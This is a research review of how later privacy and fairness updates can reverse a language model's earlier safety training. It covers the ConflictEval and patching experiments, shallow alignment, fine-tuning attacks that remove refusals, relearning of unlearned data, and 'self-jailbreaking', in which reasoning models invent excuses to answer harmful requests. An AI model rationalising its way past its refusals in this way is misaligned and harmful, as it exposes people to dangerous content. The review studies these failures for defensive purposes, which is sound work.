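A test that reliably detects a change in a deployed model can't identify the cause. The provider may have changed the weights, the system prompt or a filter. It may also have moved the model to different hardware or compressed it to save money, either of which can slightly alter the model's output probabilities. Or the tester may be in an A/B test that doesn't include most users. Using a dated snapshot and several accounts helps rule out some of these explanations, but only the provider can be certain of the cause.

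An alarm also doesn't show that safety has changed. Cheap, harmless questions about animals can reveal that the model is different, but its refusals may be exactly as before. Refusals could also weaken on one subject while the answers about animals hardly change. To learn about refusals, a tester has to send prompts that the model ought to refuse, which takes many more queries and may get the account flagged. For an attacker, an alarm is mainly useful for deciding when to start looking.

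### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A provider that signs up to the chapter writes a report for the EU's AI Office on each such model, explaining why its risks are acceptable. The provider must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation, and the code lists further post-training as a possible cause. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model.

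California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The developer must explain how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The largest developers must also include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law's thresholds for such a risk include more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

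The companies' own frameworks focus mostly on gains in capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for assessing severe risks, covers every new frontier model but covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. The late 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. An update that weakened refusals but left the model's abilities unchanged might not trigger an assessment under either policy.

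None of these texts requires a provider to rerun an earlier defence's tests after every update. The EU code comes closest, because a new risk assessment would have to consider whether the model's safeguards still work. But the duty to do one depends on whether the provider judges the change to be material, and OpenAI judged the April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle. The rules also focus on very large harms. They would probably not apply if a privacy fix made a model's answers more stereotyped, or if a later update made the model reveal someone's home address again.

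In the *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it uses regression testing to make sure the model withstands jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. This is close to the check the rules leave out, but the overview gives no results for it and doesn't mention similar retesting for privacy or bias.

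## How often does a later defence weaken an earlier one?

In the revised version of *Defenses at Odds*, Meng and colleagues applied pairs of defences to open models, one after the other, and measured how the second affected the first. The risk that the first defence had reduced rose again in 57 of 144 cases, or about 40%. Only 48 of these cases began with safety training, which makes them the relevant ones for recovering harmful answers, and the risk rose again in 18 of them. Most of the 18 rises were small, but a few were large enough for a user to notice easily.

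### The ConflictEval experiment

The ConflictEval test framework uses six models from three families: Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B from Meta, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 7B from Google, and Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B from Alibaba. The number before "B" is the approximate count of weights in billions. The companies had already trained these versions to follow instructions. M0 is each model after Meng and colleagues taught it the facts about fictional authors.

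They chose two defences for each of three risks:

- for safety, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and continuous adversarial training (CAT)
- for privacy, the unlearning methods NPO and RMU
- for fairness, the debiasing methods Unbias and task-vector editing

Any of the six defences can be applied first, followed by any of the four that target a different risk. This gives 24 ordered pairs per model and 144 across all models.

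After each step they measured the attack success rate, the privacy score and the bias score, all on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is worse. They also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to check whether the second round of training had damaged them overall. Accuracy stayed within about 3 percentage points of the starting model in all 144 cases, so a general loss of knowledge doesn't explain the results. The exam could still miss a decline in writing quality.

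### Two worked examples

The Relative Regression Rate (RRR) is the share of the first defence's risk reduction that the later one reverses. Take Llama 3.2 1B, with DPO first and NPO second. The attack success rate starts at 0.6535, falls to 0.4670 after DPO and rises to 0.5095 after NPO:

RRR = ( 0.5095 − 0.4670 ) / ( 0.6535 − 0.4670 ) = 0.0425 / 0.1865 = 0.228

After the unlearning, the model gave harmful answers to about 17 more of the 404 prompts, reversing a little under a quarter of the safety gain. NPO was very effective for privacy, cutting the privacy score from 0.70 to 0.06, so a provider that tested only for privacy would have considered this update a success.

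On Qwen2.5 7B, with CAT first and task-vector editing second, the rates are 0.6807, 0.0058 and 0.2871:

RRR = ( 0.2871 − 0.0058 ) / ( 0.6807 − 0.0058 ) = 0.2813 / 0.6749 = 0.417

The number of harmful answers rose from 7 after CAT to 348 after the debiasing, out of 1,212 (three runs of the 404 prompts). This is a far larger increase than one would expect from the RRR alone.

### The counts by type of risk

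The table gives the number of regressions in the revised paper, with the first version's counts for comparison.

| Risk that the first defence targets | Regressions, revised paper | Largest RRR, revised paper | Regressions, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 18 of 48 | 0.80 | 12 of 48 |
| Fairness | 30 of 48 | 0.72 | 31 of 48 |
| Privacy | 9 of 48 | 0.12 | 13 of 48 |
| All | 57 of 144 | 0.80 | 56 of 144 |

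Fairness looks the most fragile, and it clearly is when CAT follows a debiasing method. The bias score rose in all 12 of these cases, with an RRR between 0.19 and 0.72. This may be partly because CAT used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) 200 times that of DPO, although learning rates aren't strictly comparable between methods.

The bias score probably inflates the rest of the fairness count, because a leaning in either direction counts as bias. Once a model is very close to even, almost any change makes its score worse. Unbias brought Qwen2.5 1.5B to 0.0003, and all four later defences then raised the score, two of them by less than 0.01. A change of 0.01 means the model's preference for the stereotype moved by half a percentage point. Six of the 30 fairness regressions were smaller than 0.01.

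Privacy looks the most robust. In the worst case, applying task-vector editing to Llama 3.2 1B after NPO raised the score from 0.07 to 0.15, still far below the original 0.70. This robustness is surprising, given other evidence that a little fine-tuning can reverse unlearning. In the first version of their paper, Meng and colleagues suggest that broad training for new abilities may revive forgotten material more readily than narrow training against a particular risk.

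A less encouraging explanation is that the models had only just learned the facts about fictional authors, and almost any further training seems to erase such facts. CAT alone, without unlearning, cut the privacy score of Llama 3 8B from 0.99 to 0.22 and that of Gemma 2 2B from 0.98 to 0.15. A later defence that tends to erase these facts is unlikely to bring them back. Someone's real address, repeated across many web pages in the pre-training data, might be much harder to erase and easier to recover. The 9 of 48 is therefore weak evidence that unlearned personal data stays unlearned in a commercial model.

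### Harmful answers after safety training

Eighteen of the 48 pairs showed a regression, which is fewer than chance alone might produce. If later defences had no consistent effect on safety and the measured rates just drifted slightly up or down, about half of the pairs would show a rise. The count therefore can't establish that later defences tend to weaken safety training, and the size of the changes is more informative.

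In the other 30 pairs, the later defence lowered the attack success rate further. Averaged over all 48 pairs, the rate fell by about 3 percentage points. Eight pairs showed a rise of more than 5 points, and 16 a fall of more than 5. Rises of more than 10 points occurred in five pairs and falls of more than 10 in nine. In these experiments, then, a privacy or fairness fix was more likely to make a model safer than to make it less safe. An attacker doesn't get the average, however. One bad update is enough, and these were the five largest rises:

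| Model | First defence, then later defence | Attack success rate: M0, M1, M2 | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | CAT, then task-vector editing | 68%, 1%, 29% | 0.42 |
| Gemma 7B | CAT, then Unbias | 66%, 29%, 44% | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 2B | DPO, then Unbias | 57%, 41%, 54% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | CAT, then task-vector editing | 57%, 14%, 27% | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 2B | DPO, then NPO | 57%, 41%, 52% | 0.70 |

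Four of the five followed a debiasing method. Over all 18 regressions, though, no later defence stands out, since each of the four accounts for four or five. The counts differ more between models, with regressions in 10 of 16 pairs for the two Gemma models, 5 for the Qwen models and 3 for the Llama models. The same pair of methods can also have opposite effects on different models. Unbias after DPO raised the attack success rate by 13 points on Gemma 2 2B and lowered it by 17 on Llama 3 8B.

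The strength of the first defence also seems to matter. After DPO, later defences lowered the rate by 6 points on average, while after CAT the average change was close to zero. DPO was the weaker method on most of the models and left rates of 27% to 55%, so later training had more room to reduce them. CAT left rates of 1% to 31%, which had more room to rise, and three of the five largest regressions followed it. This comparison rests on only two methods.

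Some of the 18 regressions are very small. For example, applying Unbias after CAT on Qwen2.5 7B raised the number of harmful answers from 7 to 9 out of 1,212. The median rise was about 4 points, which a user without access to the old model would struggle to detect.

### The order of the defences

Meng and colleagues emphasise that the order of the defences matters, and for some pairs the difference is large. When task-vector editing followed CAT on Qwen2.5 7B, the final attack success rate was 29%. With CAT last, none of the 1,212 answers was harmful. The model ended up more biased, with a score of 0.14 instead of 0.05, but still less biased than at the start.

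The scores don't support always putting the safety defence last. We can compare both orders for 48 combinations of a model, a safety defence and a defence of another kind. The final attack success rate was lower with the safety defence first in 29 of them and lower with it last in 18, with one tie.

An order of updates that counts as a "conflict" can still produce the safer model. On Llama 3.2 1B, DPO followed by RMU counts as a conflict because the RMU step raised the attack success rate from 47% to 52%. The reverse order does not, because the later DPO training left the unlearning intact, but the model ended with a higher attack success rate of 56%. The RRR compares a model with its own earlier checkpoint, so it can show that an update undid something but not which sequence of updates produces the safest model.

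### Side effects on the makers' own safety training

M0 already had some safety training, because Meta, Google and Alibaba had trained these models to follow instructions and, to varying degrees, to refuse harmful requests. So when Meng and colleagues applied a privacy or fairness defence first, they were adding a fix to a partly defended model, as a provider does in practice. The 144 RRR values don't cover this step, but the published scores do.

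The attack success rate rose in nine of the 24 cases, which cover four privacy and fairness defences on each of six models. The biggest increases were on Gemma 2 2B, where the rate rose from 57% to 81% after NPO and to 73% after Unbias. On both Llama models, all four defences lowered the rate.

Nine of 24 happens to be the same proportion as 18 of 48. The sample of 24 is small, and teaching the models about fictional authors could already have disturbed their refusals. Even so, the NPO result is a larger jump than 17 of the 18 official regressions, and it comes from a single unlearning run on an ordinary released model.

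### Differences between the two versions of the paper

The totals in the two versions are almost identical, at 56 and 57, but some individual results differ greatly. Two pairs in the first version, and none in the revised version, had an RRR above 1, meaning that the first risk ended higher than it had been before any defence. Meng and colleagues called these two cases "catastrophic collapses".

One of the two was DPO followed by RMU on Llama 3.2 1B. In the first version, DPO lowered the attack success rate from 66.0% to 53.0% and RMU raised it back to 66.3%, giving an RRR of 1.02. The final rate was higher than the original by about one prompt out of 404, so the difference between a collapse and a conflict was hardly meaningful. In the revision, the RRR is only 0.31 because DPO lowered the rate more and RMU undid less. The first version used this pair as a main example when explaining conflicts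 through the models' internal activity.

The second collapse almost disappeared in the revision. Unbias followed by RMU on Qwen2.5 1.5B left a bias score of 0.299 in the first version and 0.007 in the revision, so the RRR fell from 1.11 to 0.03. But the RRR for CAT followed by task-vector editing on Qwen2.5 7B doubled from 0.21 to 0.42.

Several things differ between the two sets of measurements:

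- **Training.** The first version gives one pass over the data for DPO, and the revision gives two.
- **Judging.** In the first version, a judge model labelled each answer as harmful or not. The revision uses a numerical score with a cut-off.
- **Repetition.** The revision averages the attack success rate over three runs, a step that the first version's evaluation settings don't mention.
- **Privacy score.** The first version describes it as the overlap between the model's text and the true answer, and the revision as the share of the answer that the model predicts correctly. The scores before any defence are nearly the same in both (0.707 and 0.704 on the smallest model), so this may be a corrected description rather than a new measurement.

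None of these obviously explains why one model went from losing all of its debiasing to losing almost none. A different training run could have been enough to cause the change.

The direction of the changes was far more stable than their size. Of the 12 pairs in which the first version found a safety regression, 11 regressed again in the revision. If the two sets of results were unrelated, only four or five would have. Some of the trained models may be the same ones with new scores, so this isn't a clean replication. It is still the best evidence in either version that particular pairs of defences conflict on particular models, and that the regressions aren't all noise. How badly a given pair conflicts remains uncertain.

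### What the 144 pairs leave open

Meng and colleagues trained each sequence once, although the result of training depends partly on chance, such as the order of the examples. The pairs also aren't independent, because four of them share each first-stage model. On Gemma 2 2B, all four later defences raised the attack success rate after DPO. All four may have weakened DPO's protection, but if that one DPO run happened to produce an unusually low rate, any later change to the weights would probably look like a regression. Training the first stage several times would help to distinguish these explanations.

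The models are also small, and the evidence on whether conflicts become rarer with size is mixed. The three smaller models had regressions in 34 of their 72 pairs, compared with 23 of 72 for the three larger ones. But for pairs that began with a safety defence, the counts were closer, at 10 of 24 and 8 of 24, and the two largest rises in harmful answers were on 7-billion-weight models. These results are a poor basis for conclusions about commercial models, which are much larger and get far more safety training.

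The most important omission is probably that the experiments never combine two defences against the same risk. DPO never follows CAT, for example. But a provider will often have to fix a second jailbreak a few weeks after the first. The second fix might reinforce the first, because both train the model to refuse. It might also focus training on the new attack and weaken resistance to the old one. Fixes for similar attacks could easily interact differently from a safety fix and a privacy fix, so the 18 of 48 figure doesn't carry over to them.

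### Predicting conflicts without an experiment

Testing pairs this way takes many training runs. ConflictEval involves 36 first-stage models and 144 second-stage ones, and adding a seventh defence would mean dozens more runs. Before researchers turned to language models, they had looked for easier ways to tell which defences work together. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) surveys earlier work on pairs of defences and proposes Def\Con, a method that predicts conflicts from how each defence works. The paper's own tests used classifiers, which sort inputs into categories instead of writing text.

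They give two reasons why a later defence can conflict with an earlier one. The first is that the earlier defence may depend on a weakness that the later one removes. For example, a company can watermark a model by training it to respond unusually to certain secret inputs, which the company can later use to prove that a copy is stolen. This watermark is a backdoor, the same kind of hidden trigger that an attacker might plant. Adversarial training suppresses backdoors, so it can remove the watermark too. The second reason is that the later defence may override the changes the earlier one made.

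An existing rule of thumb held that two defences are compatible if and only if they act at different stages: on the training data, on the training itself, or on the inputs and outputs of the finished model. Duddu and colleagues compared this rule with Def\Con on eight combinations with known results and 30 that they tested themselves. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on compatible pairs and the accuracy on incompatible pairs, so guessing would score about 50%. On the eight known combinations, the rule of thumb scored 40% and Def\Con scored 90%. On the other 30, they scored 36% and 86%.

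The rule would also do badly on ConflictEval. All six defences there change the weights of a trained model, so the rule would reject all 144 pairs, even though 87 showed no regression. Def\Con's second reason is more relevant to language models, since any further training could override earlier training. But it comes close to restating the problem, because it's hard to know in advance whether unlearning a few hundred facts will override a refusal. The opposite results on Gemma and Llama suggest that this depends on the model as much as on the methods.

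Other earlier work looks at how a single defence affects risks it wasn't designed for. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, cite research in which adversarial training made models more vulnerable to privacy attacks and less fair. They also reviewed 11 software libraries for testing machine-learning models and found none that could measure such side effects across different kinds of risk. AMULET, their attempt to fill this gap, mostly covers image and tabular models, though they also tried an extension on a 3-billion-weight Llama model. The lack of standard tools is one plausible reason regressions go unnoticed, because a team that fixes a privacy problem usually has tests for privacy but not for other risks.

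### Three fixes in a row

ConflictEval stops after two defences, but a provider may add many. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, tested a sequence of three on Llama-2-7B. Each patch is a learned prefix of 50 artificial tokens that the provider places in front of every prompt, leaving the model's weights unchanged. It adds about 0.003% to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They train the prefix first by having the patched model imitate a safer model's answers, then by DPO. The aim is to let a company send customers a small file between major releases, as software companies do.

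The first patch reduced toxic language, the second gender bias, and the third harmful answers to dangerous requests. To measure toxicity, Arif and colleagues had the model continue each of 120 provocative text openings 25 times. The toxic rate is usually defined as the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation, which makes 25 tries per opening a demanding test. The rate was 100% without a patch and 43% with the toxicity patch alone. In a separate test with five continuations per opening, the toxicity patch reduced the rate to 18%.

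They compared three ways of combining patches. In sequential training, they trained the same 50-token prefix on each risk in turn. In stacking, they froze the finished patch and trained a new one beside it. In merging, they trained the patches separately and averaged their parameters. They also tried sequential training with replay, which mixes examples from the earlier risk into the later training. Stacking always included replay.

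| Method | Toxic rate after two patches | Bias score after two | Toxic rate after three patches | Bias score after three | Safe answers to harmful requests after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 100% | 0.66 | 100% | 0.66 | 10% |
| Sequential | 58% | 0.03 with replay, 0.09 without | 85% | 0.18 | 94% |
| Stacked | 83% | 0.15 | 93% | 0.22 | 100% |
| Merged | 100% | 0.60 | 99% | 0.56 | 8% |

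With sequential training, the toxic rate rose from 43% to 58% after the bias patch and to 85% after the refusal patch. The corresponding RRR values were 0.26 and 0.74, so almost three quarters of the original improvement was eventually lost. The bias score also rose slightly after the third patch, though it stayed well below its starting point. The newest protection worked almost perfectly, so a provider that tested only the latest patch would have missed these losses.

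Replay made little difference to toxicity in the two-patch experiment, where the rate was 58% with or without it, but it did help with bias. Arif and colleagues also planned to run the three-patch sequence with and without replay, but they report only one sequential result and don't say whether it used replay. The 85% figure therefore doesn't show whether replay would have protected the first patch over a longer sequence.

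Unlike the other cases, merging averaged the patches instead of applying them in order. The averaged patch barely worked against any of the three risks. This shows that averaging these prefixes removes most of their effect, but we can infer little from it about successive updates.

This experiment is somewhat closer than ConflictEval to repeated fixes for the same risk, because toxic language and dangerous instructions are both harmful output. The toxic rate went up after training on refusals, although one might have expected that training to make the model more careful in general. However, the two tests differ in form, and a model can learn to refuse requests for dangerous instructions and still continue a toxic sentence that someone else has started.

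These percentages may not hold for ordinary post-training because they come from one 2023 model, one order of patches and a very small prefix, which may have little capacity to learn three things at once. A low score can also be misleading. The bias patch alone appeared to cut the toxic rate to 0%, but text quality also fell sharply, so Arif and colleagues rightly don't count this as a safety gain. The same caution applies to some of the improvements in ConflictEval, where a judge would presumably rate a garbled answer as harmless.

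The result for stacking is the hardest to explain as simple forgetting. The toxicity patch was frozen, so later training could not overwrite it, and the model's own weights never changed. Yet the toxic rate rose from 43% to 83% after one more patch and to 93% after two. The toxicity patch no longer had the same effect on the model's output once other patches were added.

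## Why can a suppressed behaviour come back?

A suppressed behaviour can come back because most defences leave the underlying ability in the model. A later update can therefore restore the behaviour just by weakening whatever suppresses it, even if the first defence is unchanged, as happened with Arif and colleagues' frozen toxicity patch.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a suppressed behaviour can come back. One of them, the counteraction account, comes from experiments in which one defence follows another. The others come from research on attacks, ordinary fine-tuning or unlearning, so it is less certain that they apply to a provider's safety updates.

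### A push in the opposite direction

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. A defence changes the model's weights so that a harmful prompt produces different activations, which lead to a refusal. If we picture each list as a point in space, the defence moves the point. According to the counteraction account, a later update causes a regression when it pushes the point back.

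In the revised *Defenses at Odds*, Meng and colleagues test this with a measure of directional compatibility, RDC. Let h0, h1 and h2 be the activations of M0, M1 and M2 for the same input. The first defence moves them by h1 − h0, and the later one moves them by h2 − h1. RDC shows whether the later movement continues or reverses the first:

sign of RDC = sign of [ (h2 − h1) · (h1 − h0) ]

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive if the later movement goes partly in the same direction as the first, zero if the two are at right angles, and negative if the later movement partly reverses the first. Suppose there were only two activations. The first defence moved them from (0, 0) to (4, 0), and the later update moved them to (3, 5). The later movement is (−1, 5), so the dot product is −4. Most of this movement is in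 a new direction, but it also undoes a quarter of what the first defence did.

Meng and colleagues report RDC for 11 cases selected from 144. It was negative in all eight cases where the first risk rose again and positive in all three where it did not. If the sign were unrelated to regressions, a split this clean would occur about once in 165 times. That calculation assumes the choice of cases didn't favour the hypothesis, and 11 cases can't establish how often the pattern holds across all 144.

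The size of RDC predicts the damage poorly, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. Two cases use the same defences, DPO followed by NPO. On Llama 3.2 1B, RDC was −1.789 and the later defence reversed 23% of the safety gain. On Gemma 2 2B, RDC was only −0.050, but the later defence reversed 70%. One possible reason is that refusal depends on a threshold. The further a model's activations are past the threshold, the larger the shift it could withstand, so a small shift could remove many refusals from a model only just past it.

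RDC describes how the activations changed, so a negative value could be a side effect of whatever caused the regression. A restoration test checks for a causal role by running the weakened model with some of its activations reset to their values in the protected model, then measuring the risk again. If the risk falls, the changes to those activations caused at least part of the regression. But resetting a whole layer reverses everything the update changed there, so a lower risk doesn't show that the push along one particular direction was the cause.

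The first version of the paper used activation patching to find the layers that matter most to each defence. In the layers important to both, the two sets of weight changes had a cosine similarity of −0.69 when the defences were applied in a conflicting order and −0.09 when they were applied in a harmless one. A value of −1 would mean changes in exactly opposite directions. With so many weights, −0.69 is very unlikely to arise by chance, and it suggests that the later training reversed much of the earlier training in those layers.

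The activations gave weaker evidence. For each layer of Llama 3.2 1B, Meng and colleagues found the main direction in which DPO alone moved the activations, and did the same for RMU. The cosine between the two directions fell from +0.25 at layer 3 to −0.03 at layer 6 and −0.10 at layer 7. Two random directions in a space of about 2,000 dimensions, like this one, typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so the value at layer 6 could easily be noise. The regression they were trying to explain was also much smaller in the revised paper.

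### The first few words of an answer

Safety training may change little more than how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow safety alignment. A simplified formula shows why it would be fragile:

P(harmful answer) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation, given a compliant opening)

Suppose that before safety training, a model begins its reply compliantly 80% of the time, and 90% of those replies go on to give a harmful answer. The model then gives a harmful answer 72% of the time. Safety training cuts the probability of a compliant opening to 1% but doesn't change how often a harmful answer follows one, so the rate drops to 0.9%. If a later update raises the probability of a compliant opening to 10%, the rate rises to 9%. (These numbers are invented.) The model hasn't learned anything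 new about the harmful subject, because it could always give a harmful answer after a compliant opening.

Qi and colleagues first tested base models, which have had no safety training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began each answer with a short apology and refusal. For Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary text, people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help, and the models presumably learned this pattern in pre-training. A developer could therefore make a base model look about as safe as a safety-trained one just by making it more likely to begin its answers with a refusal.

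Safety training seems to work largely by changing the first few tokens of a model's answer. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions on a set of harmful answers and found that their predictions differed much more at the first few tokens than at later ones. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful output rose quickly from near zero to more than 50% as the supplied text got longer.

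Training puts little pressure on a model to change what it writes after the opening of an answer. People who write example answers don't naturally write refusals that start halfway through a harmful reply. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful continuation that the reward model would penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) also argues mathematically that training has little to correct late in an answer, because the preceding text already largely determines what follows. Under the paper's assumptions, DPO and training on example answers both mainly change predictions for the early tokens and leave later predictions close to those of the base model.

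Refusals may disappear quickly partly because they depend on the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six, and the model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens. A privacy fix contains no such examples, so it should weaken refusals far less. But if refusals depend on so few tokens, an update could still weaken them without changing much else.

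The same comparison could test whether shallow alignment explains the regressions that Meng and colleagues found. If it does, M1 and M2 should differ most at the start of their answers to harmful prompts. If the differences are spread evenly through the answers, the regressions probably have another cause.

*ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current safety alignment as shallow, presents a method for training a model to write an assessment of the request and then a decision before it answers. This training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision. A later update would probably have to disturb more of the model's output to remove the protection, although the protection would still depend heavily on the decision.

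### Many small changes inside the network

A defence can also leave an ability intact by bypassing the part of the network that produces it. In 2024 Lee and colleagues suggested that DPO reduces toxic text mainly by turning down a small number of "toxic neurons", units whose output makes toxic words more likely. If so, the neurons are still there, and a later update could turn them up again.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), using four models and 1,199 prompts that tend to draw toxic continuations. In each pre-DPO model, they set only the toxic neurons' activations to their post-DPO averages. If Lee and colleagues were right, this should have removed most of the toxicity. Even with 256 neurons per model, it achieved only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction.

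DPO shifted the activations of neurons throughout the network, usually by small amounts. Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity afterwards and the rest contributed more, so the improvement was the net result of many opposing changes. When Yang and colleagues transferred only the changes that reduced toxicity, they matched or exceeded DPO's effect in two models and achieved 85% and 94% of it in the other two. The weights hardly changed. The vector that each neuron adds to the network's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with its version before DPO.

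A net effect like this could be easy to weaken. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the changes that reduce toxicity add up to 100 units and the opposing changes to 80, for a net gain of 20. If a later update weakens only the first group, by 10%, the net gain falls to 10, which is half the original protection. Yang and colleagues didn't train the models further after DPO, so they didn't test whether this happens. Protection spread over so many neurons might also be robust, if the effects of later training on them mostly cancel out.

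This result counts against the simple bypass account, at least for toxicity. It is compatible with counteraction, because many small shifts can add up to a movement in one direction, which later training could reverse.

### Protections that the model stops using

A model can fail at something it has learned without losing the knowledge behind it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) distinguish this knowledge from task alignment, the model's ability to apply it to a particular task, in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. When a model loses only task alignment, they call it spurious forgetting.

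In one experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat initially refused every harmful test request. After training on ten examples from a known fine-tuning attack, it refused none. Training it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals then brought the refusal rate back to about 99%.

The model may have kept its safety training all along, or ten examples may be enough to teach a model to refuse from scratch. Qi and colleagues made base models almost as safe as safety-trained ones just by starting their responses with the first words of a refusal, and ten refusals could probably teach a model to start that way. A better test would be to give the same ten examples to a model with no safety training.

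The more convincing evidence comes from an artificial dataset. Zheng and colleagues trained a new language model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this new training, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in the new training, trained them on half of the original questions, and tested them on the other half. A model that had really forgotten the facts in the second half would fail this test. Accuracy recovered to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for copies from the end.

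The first 150 steps also changed the weights in nearly the same set of directions as the original question training, while later steps changed them in quite different directions. Zheng and colleagues infer that the early steps mainly undid the earlier alignment. This resembles counteraction, although Zheng's tasks involved recalling facts and Meng and colleagues studied safety, privacy and bias.

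If a safety regression is of this kind, the provider can probably repair it with a few suitable examples. Until then, the user benefits as much as if the model had lost the protection permanently.

### Training for other purposes

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Alssum and colleagues found this when they customised models for ordinary tasks, and Qi and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar results. Shallow alignment is a plausible explanation. Data for mathematics or customer service usually consist of requests followed by helpful answers, so training makes the model more likely to begin its responses helpfully and gives it no examples of refusal. If this change carries over to harmful requests, the model complies with them.

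Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can fail less directly. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared original models with reasoning models that developers had made by training them further, mostly on mathematics, science and code. The reasoning models had 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful prompts, while the reasoning models did so for 60% to 95%. Yong and Bach set the threshold for harm at only 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, which probably raises these rates, but they used the same threshold for both sets of models.

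In many cases the model wrote in its reasoning that the request was harmful, then made an excuse for answering it, such as assuming without any basis in the prompt that the user was a researcher or that the scenario was fictional. Yong and Bach call this pattern self-jailbreaking and found it in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The models still had the information they needed to refuse, since they correctly labelled 95% to 99% of the prompts as unsafe when asked only whether each one was safe.

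To test whether the excuses matter, Yong and Bach studied 102 examples from one model. They found one direction in its activations associated with compliance and another associated with judging a request harmful. An excuse moved the activations 3.1 units towards compliance and 2.9 units away from perceived harmfulness. They then had the model rewrite the sentence until it contained no excuse, keeping the earlier reasoning the same, and both shifts almost vanished. When they left the excuse in and pushed the activations back towards perceived harmfulness, the model refused more often. This is good evidence that the excuses contribute to the harmful answers, at least in this model.

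Yong and Bach contrast self-jailbreaking with ordinary forgetting, in which later training suppresses refusals. The contrast is less sharp with spurious forgetting, where the model keeps the relevant knowledge, as it does in self-jailbreaking. But self-jailbreaking depends on the reasoning step. Yong and Bach cite a study in which preventing reasoning made such models substantially safer, a result that does not obviously follow from the other accounts.

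Adding just 50 examples of safety reasoning to about 1,000 ordinary ones was enough to produce a model that refused more than 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of its safe answers still contained an excuse in the reasoning, so the safety examples seem to have made excuses less effective without eliminating them.

Self-jailbreaking can't explain the regressions in ConflictEval, whose models answer without a separate reasoning stage. Even in reasoning models, it leaves 40% to 80% of the harmful answers unexplained. It matters most when a provider adds reasoning ability to a safety-trained model without including safety examples.

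### Unlearned facts that return

A fact that returns after unlearning is especially clear evidence of suppression. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) introduced the idea of benign relearning, in which further training on public or loosely related text can bring back what a model has unlearned, even though the text doesn't contain it.

The most telling experiments test a model on facts that were left out of its retraining. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Deeb and Roger, who fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and found that others returned too. If the facts are independent of one another, the retraining can't have taught the model the ones it left out, so the weights must still have contained information about them. The same reasoning applies to Zheng and colleagues' test with two halves of a question set.

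When the facts are related, the test also needs a control, because a model might infer a missing fact from its new training data. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), the control is a model retrained without the forgotten data. Ideally, it should not recover that data after the same fine-tuning, while the unlearned model tends to recover it. But *When Forgotten Facts Return* found that the retrained model also recovered some missing links in experiments on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between items. The unlearned model's recovery is therefore evidence of incomplete unlearning only to the extent that it exceeds the retrained model's.

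Researchers disagree about which training data restore unlearned facts. *BLUR* (2025) tested text ranging from loosely related material to unrelated material, such as facts about car brands, and meaningless filler. All of it partly reversed the unlearning, but text that overlapped more with the forgotten material had a stronger effect. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* attributes relearning more to similar sentence structure than to a shared subject. These findings are compatible if texts on the same subject often have similar sentence structure.

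*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory that could explain why forgotten material returns. Training on one sentence also changes the probabilities of others, because they depend on the same weights. Forgotten material returns if training on new text, on balance, raises the probability of answers that contain it more than the probability of answers that don't. The theory covers methods such as negative preference optimization (NPO) and facts that a model learned in fine-tuning, but not facts from pre-training, which a real removal request would usually concern.

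Recovery can also be modest. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) took models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text. The models' scores on questions about these subjects stayed well below those of the original models.

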